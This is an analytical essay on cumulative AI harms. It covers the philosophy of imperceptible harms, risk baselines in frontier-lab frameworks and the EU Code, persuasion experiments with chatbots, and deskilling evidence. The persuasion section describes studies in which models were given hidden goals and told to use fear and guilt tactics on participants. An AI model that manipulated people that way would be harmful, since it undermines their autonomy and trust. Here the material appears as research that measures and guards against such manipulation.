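In this example, a good track record is less reassuring than it seems. If the loss would be visible at once and the first 25 releases were harmless, the trigger must be among the remaining 25, so the next release has an expected loss of 40. If the harm is slow, the company may not know whether the trigger has already passed. Outside the example, nobody knows that a trigger exists, and a long run of harmless releases is some evidence that it doesn't.

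Kagan accepts that special information can change the answer. A customer who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day could buy the 67th with a clear conscience, because the next order comes at 75. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that the expected effect of one act can differ from the average effect of all of them. For example, if schools were certain to keep teaching essay-writing unless students used AI far more than they do now, the next release would have almost no chance of ending those lessons, whatever the average effect of 50 releases. The figure of 20 depends on each release being equally likely to be the trigger.

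### Harms without a trigger

Parfit's dials seem to have no trigger, since no single step makes a difference that a victim can feel. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. If someone asks a victim "are you in pain?" at every setting, the answer is "no" at 0 and "yes" at 1,000, so it must change somewhere, if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one. The step that changes the answer makes a perceptible difference, and each torturer risks being the one who causes it.

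Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, denies that Kagan's argument shows a trigger in every case. The boundary between discomfort and pain may be vague, she argues, just as no single grain of sand seems to turn a small pile into a heap. Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that people misdescribe these cases. Either many of the acts make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and the expected harm is much the same either way. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr agrees with Nefsky that Kagan's argument has serious shortcomings, but thinks the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in all such cases.

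For cases without a trigger, Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens, as long as the act contributes to progress and isn't superfluous. A pint of water helps if the men might otherwise go thirsty because too few people gave, but not if the cart is already full. Similarly, a company that makes its chatbot slightly less manipulative helps to prevent a harm if the outcome is still open and depends partly on how many companies do the same. *What Is the Point of Helping?* questions this account on the grounds that it is not obvious why anyone has a reason to help if the result would have been the same anyway.

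Pre-release tests, too, can miss small differences. If random variation moves a model's score by three points, testers won't notice that the model is two points worse than its predecessor. In Kagan's example, a victim who cannot tell setting 777 from 778 can easily tell 100 from 500. Similarly, testers who compared a new model with one from several years earlier might see a difference that they would miss when comparing successive models.

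### Moving and fixed baselines

Suppose a rule allows each model to be up to 2% more harmful than the last, on some agreed scale, and a company uses the whole allowance every time. The rule has a moving baseline, because each model becomes the comparison point for the next. A fixed baseline would compare every model with the original, which scores 100 in this table.

| Release | Harm score | Increase on previous model | Increase on original | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline |
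|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 102.0 | 2% | 2% | Pass | Pass |
| **2** | 104.0 | 2% | 4% | Pass | Fail |
| **10** | 121.9 | 2% | 22% | Pass | Fail |
| **20** | 148.6 | 2% | 49% | Pass | Fail |

The moving baseline also doesn't limit the total increase per year. A company that released models twice as often could add twice as many 2% increases, and one whose new model was 4% worse could split the change across two releases.

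The example shows only what the rule would permit. In practice, models may well become less harmful in some respects, and a moving baseline can then be stricter than a fixed one. If a company had brought the score down to 80, a fixed baseline of 100 would let the next model undo all that progress, while the moving baseline would reject any score above 81.6. Requiring models to pass both comparisons would prevent both kinds of slippage.

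### Baselines in company frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum calls the danger of a moving baseline "risk creep". It warns that several models may each add too little risk to count as "net new" but together raise the overall risk considerably. Its survey of members' policies in June 2025 found no common approach.

| Company | What it compared risk with | Did the comparison move? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The tools of 2021, though it could adjust its safeguards in response to other companies' models | Partly |
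| **Anthropic** | The situation in 2023, though it could reconsider its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones | Partly |
| **Google** | Its own thresholds, though it could adjust security if similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Partly |
| **Meta** | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Yes |
| **Microsoft** | Tools and information currently available, including models that anyone can download | Yes |
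| **Amazon** | Other public research and existing tools | Yes |

If one company's model made a harm possible last year, that harm is no longer new by the standard in the bottom three rows. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as current ones, and share enough information to support this. But that baseline also moves, since it would fall if companies in general became less careful.

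Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a clause on marginal risk. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share enough information to support the claim that they are.

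The condition on overall risk doesn't specify the starting point for measuring an increase. Suppose a rival's release raises the risk from 100 to 110, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add another 2. That is an increase of less than 2% from 110 and might not seem meaningful, though the total would then be 12% above the original 100. If the starting point moves after every release, the condition would allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards this way many times.

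The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival should stop OpenAI from joining a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to the standards of the least careful company. Each time that company relaxed its safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own and still have slightly stronger ones. The public announcements would at least let outsiders add up the changes.

OpenAI usually requires no additional safety measures when it adapts a model that did not reach the High threshold, for example by training it further, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. OpenAI doesn't explain whether its staff should compare a model adapted more than once with the original or with the previous version. This may not matter much for biological weapons and cyberattacks, because the High threshold stays fixed and a series of small increases would eventually reach it, but deskilling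 and the erosion of shared knowledge have no such threshold to stop them.

### The EU Code's reference models

The European Commission's Code lets a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, such as harmful manipulation. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
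- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference, and has no other reason to believe, that the new model materially increases the risk.

The company must leave a safety margin for errors and missing information. It must still do its own assessment of the new model, but it does not need independent evaluators to test it. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can also skip its six-monthly updates to the EU's AI Office.

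The Code doesn't directly address whether a model that received these exemptions can serve as a reference for the next one. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". The company must also have found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. A company that has done everything the Code required for an exempted model could argue that the model qualifies. But the Code refers elsewhere to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that an exempted model has not completed all of it. This stricter reading seems better and also fits the signatories' promise to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

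The difference matters because companies may disregard "minor increases" in ability that do not materially increase the risk. If exempted models can become references, a company could compare each model only with the last and disregard each small increase. On the stricter reading, it must compare every model with the same fully assessed one, so disregarded increases cannot accumulate.

Even then, a later model can become the reference if it goes through the full process and the company finds its risks acceptable. For manipulation, that process includes measurable tiers, so the company should detect a large accumulated increase if it sets the tiers sensibly and doesn't change them. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped for any model that relied on it.

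Elsewhere the Code uses a moving baseline. A company need not follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, so it makes sense that the exemption covers more models as the downloadable ones improve.

### Who should answer for the total?

The Forum mainly objects that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. If a company held back a model that had drifted too far from a standard set in 2023, its customers could switch to a rival's worse model. The harm would continue, and the careful company would have less money and influence to reduce it. The Forum doubts that companies could keep to a fixed standard for long unless the whole industry adopted one. It adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, which a comparison with 2023 would leave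 out.

This is a strong argument against automatically banning any model that fails the comparison, but a weak one against making the comparison. A company could publish how its model compares with both the last release and a fixed starting point, then explain why it was releasing the model anyway. The company would lose little, and regulators could see the changes adding up across releases.

The objection also works better for some harms than for others. If instructions for making a weapon are already public, a model that repeats them adds little or no harm. Slow harms can often still grow. If one chatbot already takes up some of the time a student would have spent writing, a second can take up more, and the first one's existence doesn't justify the added harm. Comparing a model with what is already available is reasonable when the model replaces an existing source of harm, but misleading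 when it adds to one.

Companies can also reply that no single developer should answer for the total harm that many have caused. Kagan's work gives them some support, because he rejects dividing a joint effect into equal shares. If five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough, equal shares would credit each person with five lives. Joining the group would then count as better than saving someone else who would otherwise die, even though the group didn't need a fifth member. By the same reasoning, an equal share of the industry's harm might be far more or far less than a company actually added.

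But a company can still be held responsible for what its own releases add, both individually and in total. Like the self-torturer, it made all of those choices itself, so it cannot blame their total effect on others. Responsibility for the part that others caused is harder to assign, and a company usually lacks the information to measure that part. One possible approach comes from environmental law, which sometimes requires a developer to consider a project's effects together with those of other projects.

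Finally, benefits accumulate too. Nefsky describes a version of the torturers in which each receives a noticeable benefit for adding an unnoticeable amount of pain. Chappell responds in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that if each benefit outweighs the pain added, the whole series is worthwhile, and if it doesn't, the individual steps weren't worthwhile either. In the earlier example, 50 releases with benefits of 30 each would bring a total benefit of 1,500 against a loss of 1,000.

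The arithmetic is right, and it shows why the harms shouldn't be added up without the benefits. A model that is 49% more manipulative than its distant predecessor may also be far better at diagnosing disease. But the argument works only if the company counts the small harms at their real size. A company can easily measure a release's benefits through sales and the model's new abilities, but the harm may be too small for its tests to detect. If each release brings a benefit of 15 and a harm of 20 that the company records as zero, every release looks worthwhile, yet 50 releases bring 750 in benefits and 1,000 in harm. The gains and losses may also fall on different people, whereas the self-torturer received the money and suffered the pain himself.

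## Persuasion in one conversation and across a population

Of the four slow harms, manipulation is the easiest to study by experiment. Researchers ask people for an opinion, let them talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then ask again. Most of these conversations last a few minutes, but critics fear an influence that builds over years and reaches whole countries. Estimating that influence from the experiments requires assumptions about how fast the effect fades and what else people hear.

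### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

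The models persuaded people mainly by making a lot of factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have worried about, added less than one point. But the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When a version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to produce a million facts eventually runs out of good ones. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing.

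Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates instead of policies. In late summer 2024, they had Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in their Nature commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the effect was larger than that of a typical political advertisement. However, Science News reported that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, people moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had liked less.

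Google DeepMind, which has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, published nine studies in March 2026 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering people towards a risky investment fund. In some conversations, they also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. The comparison group read cards that were also one-sided, so the studies measure what the model adds to one-sided reading, not the full effect of hearing only one side.

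When the topic was public policy, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more successful. A developer who only counted manipulative tactics could therefore misjudge how much a model changes people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their studies of individuals only partly address manipulation of whole societies. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that the results don't necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

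*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including debating champions and professional canvassers. The AI beat every group. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters, so its advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver.

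| | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Akbulut and colleagues, 2026 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 76,977 in the UK | More than 2,300 in the US | 10,101 in the UK, US and India | 6,923 |
| **Comparison** | People who had no persuasive conversation | Two groups, each with a different candidate's chatbot | People who read one-sided cards | People who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic |
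| **Effect straight afterwards** | 9.4 points on average | 2 to 3 points | Strongest on finance, weaker on policy, weakest on health | 12.9 points, among those who answered again later |
| **Effect later** | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month | About a third after a month | None reported | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

### How quickly the effect fades

The last figure in the table is the most informative about slow harm because its follow-up came much later than the others. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same issues again in September 2026, 14% of the AI's effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. A shift of 1.9 points is modest, but it came from conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. People who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would probably not have kept it up for months.

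Other effects fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats spent ten minutes talking with a chatbot playing a typical Republican. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of the increase had gone within a week. In the 2026 contest, AI also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on their giving.

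Measuring opinions may also be a poor way to predict what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that its effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour.

### A conversation every month

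Suppose someone discusses an issue with a chatbot once a month, and the chatbot always argues for the same side. Each conversation moves the person by 3 points, at the upper end of Lin and colleagues' result for the United States. By the next conversation, 40% of the accumulated shift survives, which is close to what the one-month follow-ups found. Then:

shift after this conversation = 0.4 × shift after the previous one + 3

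| Conversation | Shift straight afterwards | Shift left a month later |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| **2** | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| **3** | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| **6** | 5.0 | 2.0 |

As in the earlier model of accumulating harm, the shift levels off at the amount added divided by the fraction lost each month, which is 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points. Ten years of conversations would produce hardly any more shift than six months of them. The shift falls back to 2 points before each conversation, so on polling day it would be somewhere between 2 and 5.

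The shift in this example never becomes irreversible. If the conversations stopped, it would drop from 5 points to 2 after one month and to 0.3 after three. But the result of an election held in the meantime would still stand, so a temporary change of opinion could have a lasting effect.

The example rests on several assumptions. The table below changes one at a time, again with invented numbers.

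| Assumption | How it could fail | New result |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole shift fades at the same rate** | 0.4 points from each conversation never fade | These remainders alone reach almost 10 points after two years |
| **Every conversation has the same effect** | Each one moves the person 30% of the way to a maximum shift of 10 points | Settles at 4.2 |
| **The person talks every month** | They talk every two months | Settles at 3.6 |
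| **Nobody argues for the other side** | Rival messages push back by 2 points a month | Settles at 1.7 |
| **Fading doesn't depend on other people** | Friends have moved the same way, so 70% survives each month | Settles at 10 |

The assumption that the effect fades at a steady rate looks wrong. If only 40% of the effect survived each month, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten, far less than the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Some of the effect apparently fades quickly while the rest lasts much longer. If the lasting part were permanent, regular conversations could keep adding to it until the person's view could shift no further. But it may instead be fading slowly, and a single late follow-up cannot distinguish the two.

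Repeated conversations may also become less effective. In the American experiment, chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the candidate the chatbot was promoting. Someone who has already heard the best arguments may similarly have little reason to move again. But people might come to trust a chatbot more as they use it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that, among people who discussed the news with an AI over a month, the rate of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. This could reflect growing reliance, but people may also have learned that the AI was usually right.

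*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that could help test the effect of repetition. It contains four weekly conversations with each of 770 Italian adults, who kept to the same topic and model throughout and reported after each conversation how far their opinion had changed. But all of them talked to an AI, so researchers could not easily tell how their opinions would have changed without one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the persuasive effect.

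The Italian study also had difficulty keeping people talking: of the 2,644 who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations. Outside a study, people who dislike politics may never start such a conversation. If a tenth of a country had the monthly conversations in the example and nobody else changed their mind, the national average would move by at most half a point.

### From one user to a whole country

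An average can also hide shifts in opposite directions. If half of a country's chatbot users shifted 5 points to the left and half 5 points to the right, the average would not change, but the country might become more divided. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore a source they dislike. Each person in the experiments heard one side without interruption.

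But chatbots from different companies may not offer different points of view. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how conversations with six models changed people's beliefs about 65 policy questions and found no significant overall difference between the models. If their influence is similar, people who switch from one chatbot to another may hear much the same thing. This shared influence could be good or bad. The shifts resembled those in deliberative polls, in which members of the public study and discuss an issue before giving their opinion, so the models may have helped people think the questions through.

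Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election illustrate the problem of generalizing from individuals to a population. Academic researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of thousands of consenting users for about three months. Some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by an algorithm, and their political attitudes ended up much like those of users whose feeds hadn't changed.

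The algorithms could still have had a large influence on American politics that comparing the two groups would miss, because both groups lived in the same country. If newspapers wrote angrier headlines because the algorithm rewarded them, people in both groups could read those headlines. They could also vote for politicians who had adapted to the algorithm, and talk to friends whose feeds had not changed. Giving one person a different feed leaves all of this in place.

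The algorithms could have had this wider effect without it appearing in the experiments' results, but the experiments don't show that they did. Nor does a 3-point shift in an experiment mean that a country would move by 3 points if everyone used the chatbot. Opponents might notice the campaign and respond, or most users might ask the chatbot about unrelated things, such as recipes.

Persuasion may also fade more slowly across a population than in an experiment. After an experiment, participants go back to friends, colleagues and newspapers that the chatbot has not influenced. Some of the fading may happen because these people argue with them or keep repeating the older view. If everyone used chatbots with the same slant, fewer people would be left to do this, and more of each shift might survive. The last row of the table on assumptions therefore doubles the result to 10 points. No one could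 detect this effect by assigning a few thousand strangers to chatbots, because their friends would be outside the experiment.

### Modest effects or a large total?

Sceptics can point to effects that are mostly modest and shrink a great deal within a year. People also seem able to protect themselves. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) similarly found that a short warning before the conversation helped.

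Sceptics also doubt that people will choose to have the long, information-heavy conversations that persuade best, because these take effort and most people have other things to do. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this doubt in both their 2025 and 2026 papers, even though they found large immediate effects. In online media generally, how often people see a message varies much more than how persuasive each message is, so a persuasive chatbot that few people ask about politics may have less effect than a weaker advertisement that many people see.

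Those who worry more about AI persuasion answer that people may encounter political content without seeking it out. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of a chatbot that answers a question about dinner by mentioning Kamala Harris's favourite dish. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with AI shifted opinions even when the AI was not instructed to persuade. Warnings and labels may not help much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored product after receiving a warning and seeing a "Sponsored" label, a fall of 5.7 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

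Small effects can matter at scale. Suppose, in another invented example, that 2 million of a country's 10 million voters use chatbots with the same slant, and 1% of those users switch from one leading candidate to the other. Those 20,000 switches move the gap between the candidates by 40,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total. That would decide a very close election but not most others.

In the 2026 contest, people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. If one company's model spread the same mistakes to millions of people, those people might not correct one another. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist, called politically biased fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance" in a commentary on the 2025 studies. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that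 companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But they say persuasive AI could also help small charities compete with richer organisations, and could leave people better informed if it were accurate.

Both sides can overstate what the experiments imply for a chatbot that leans slightly towards one party. Warnings are less useful against such a lean, because users may never notice it. But a slight lean is also likely to persuade people much less than a model making the strongest case it can. If it moved people by 0.3 points a month instead of 3, and the other assumptions held, the shift would settle at half a point. The critics' case for slow harm from ordinary use therefore depends on effects that last unusually long, or on changes in newspapers, parties and friendships that experiments on individuals don't measure.

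Besides testing which way a model leans, developers could measure before release how far one conversation moves people's views. If they were willing to delay release by a month, they could then contact the same people again to see how much of the effect remained. A ten-month follow-up would be impractical for most releases. However, how quickly the effect fades probably depends a good deal on people and their surroundings as well as on the model, so developers could start with estimates from earlier models and correct them after release.

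## When lost skills become hard to recover

When a chatbot shifts someone's opinion, most of the shift fades after the conversations stop. But a lost skill doesn't return when people switch off the machine that replaced it, because somebody has to practise it again or learn it from the beginning.

How hard it is to recover a skill depends on what has been lost. Skilled people get rusty when they stop practising. Learners who rely on a machine from the start may never acquire the skill. Eventually, a profession may run out of people who can teach the skill.

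| Loss | Example | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rust** | A pilot who rarely flies by hand becomes clumsy at it | Practice |
| **Failure to learn** | A student gets every answer from a chatbot | Teaching |
| **Loss of teachers** | The last engineers who know how to make a material retire | Rediscovery from records and experiments |

The loss of a skill is plausibly irreversible in practice only when no one is left to teach it, as when the last speaker of an unwritten language dies. But researchers have mostly studied skills fading from disuse and people failing to learn them in the first place, which they can measure within months.

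### Rusty experts

The best-known evidence that AI erodes experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on some days and off others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

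Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to a machine's prompts become less focused when working without them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

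The study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so other changes could explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out the effects of other differences in patients or workload. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

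With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Lost skill could explain this if the AI made up for only about half of the loss. But harder working conditions or different patients could also have lowered detection, whether the AI was on or off.

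A Norwegian trial suggests that any loss of skill may be temporary. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

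| Doctors | Before AI | AI on | AI off again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, 19 experienced** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| **Norway, 6 experienced** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Norway, 7 less experienced** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's researchers, therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Their results don't rule out a modest decline among experienced doctors, though probably not one as large as in Poland. The less experienced doctors gained up to two years' practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

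Another study followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study. The research team included developers of the AI system, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, suggest that doctors with a reliable AI system might also shift some effort from watching for polyps to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about what they find. A detection rate would reflect the reduced vigilance but not the improvement in those other tasks.

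Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues pointed to aviation, where a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann linked heavy automation to weaker manual flying. A rusty pilot can regain the skill fairly easily by practising in a simulator with an instructor. But if the autopilot fails in a storm before then, the pilot has no time to retrain, and a temporary loss of skill could cause permanent harm.

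### Learners who never acquire the skill

A learner has no earlier ability to fall back on. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects students learning mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. Then everyone took a test without AI.

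| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary ChatGPT** | 48% more | 17% lower |
| **Hint-giving tutor** | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues think that students used ordinary ChatGPT as a crutch. The AI tutor avoided most of the harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who solved more than twice as many practice problems with it learned no more than those who worked alone. Success in practice was therefore a poor guide to learning. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. People who don't know they lack a skill are unlikely to ask for help.

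*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied adults learning on the job. 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the others learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. The two researchers also watched recordings of every participant and identified six ways of using the assistant.

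| How participants used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| **Had it write code, then made sure they understood the code** | 24 minutes | 86% |
| **Asked for code together with explanations** | 24 minutes | 68% |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 22 minutes | 65% |
| **Had it do all the coding** | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| **Relied on it more and more as they went along** | 22 minutes | 35% |
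| **Repeatedly had it find and fix errors** | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who used the AI in any of the top three ways scored about as well as those without it, or better. But each row describes only about four people on average, and they chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn, so making everyone ask for them might not produce the same scores.

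Shen and Tamkin's experiment used GPT-4o as the assistant, which answered questions in a chat window. Today's coding agents can do much more of the work themselves, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that they raise productivity but harm understanding.

None of this shows a permanent loss. The Turkish students missed part of a few lessons, which a teacher could go over again, and the programmers could spend another hour with Trio. A failure to learn becomes much more serious if it continues through a whole education, or if nobody is left who learned the older way.

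### When nobody is left to teach

A profession that loses all its experts may be unable to start again from the manual, because some of what experts know is tacit. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes tacit knowledge as embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. For example, a cook may know from the feel of a dough that it needs more water without being able to say exactly how they know.

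MacKenzie and Spinardi found that such knowledge mattered even in designing nuclear weapons. Manhattan Project physicists had expected the design to be fairly simple once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. In The Independent, the two wrote that one future Nobel laureate advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" become uninvented. A country that later wanted them would have to reinvent much of the process.

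The United States came close to this with Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. It stopped making the material and, in the early 1990s, decided to dismantle the factory. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began planning to make Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency no longer knew how. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the expert staff had retired or left.

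The NNSA allowed two years to relearn the process in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007, the final batches still had problems. The first refurbished warhead was a year behind schedule, and the agency spent an extra $69 million, including $23 million on developing a substitute material.

The auditors blamed poor management as well as lost knowledge. For instance, the agency moved money away from a small pilot plant where staff could have practised. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denies having forgotten the recipe but concedes that retirements made the task harder. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* mentions that an impurity turned out to be important. A written procedure can easily leave out this sort of detail.

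Yet the agency had been making usable Fogbank again since spring 2008, and said that the new material was at least as good as the old. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, according to a Los Alamos article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Fogbank is therefore good evidence that losing the people who can teach a skill is expensive, but it gives little reason to think the loss is permanent. However, the agency had weapons laboratories full of scientists with related skills and a government willing to pay, and a hospital or a small trade might have neither.

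AI itself could make this kind of loss less likely. A system that can do the work might also be able to teach it, as the Turkish students' tutor did to some extent, and it could preserve an expert's explanations after the expert retires. But this wouldn't help much if the system failed or had a flaw that only an experienced human could recognise.

### Beginners as future teachers

Most professions produce experts by employing beginners. A junior programmer fixes small faults while a senior one checks the work, and after some years the junior can check other people's work. If AI fixes the small faults more cheaply, an employer has less reason to hire the junior. Training juniors anyway would help the profession, but the employer would pay for it, and a rival could later hire them away.

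Some researchers think it is already getting harder for beginners to become experts. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers to open-source software with experienced mentors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites work that calls generative AI "seniority-biased", implying that it favours experienced workers over beginners.

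A drop in hiring would take a long time to reduce the number of experts. Suppose a profession has 1,200 experts, spread evenly across 30-year careers, so that 40 retire each year, and training takes ten years. If employers stopped hiring beginners, nothing would seem wrong for the first ten years, because people already in training would replace the experts who retired.

| Hiring resumes after | Experts at that time | Lowest number reached later |
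|---|---|---|
| **5 years** | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| **10 years** | 1,200 | 800 |
| **20 years** | 800 | 400 |
| **30 years** | 400 | 0 |

In year 30 the profession still has 400 experts, a third of its original number. The last of them will retire in year 40, just as trainees hired in year 30 would finish. If hiring resumed any later, no experts would be left to complete the training, and the profession could not recover its lost skills.

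But that result holds only if hiring stops completely. If employers hired half as many beginners as before, the profession would shrink to 600 experts and stay there. It might be too small to meet demand, but it would still have plenty of teachers. So even a large fall in entry-level hiring is only an early warning and doesn't show that a skill is disappearing.

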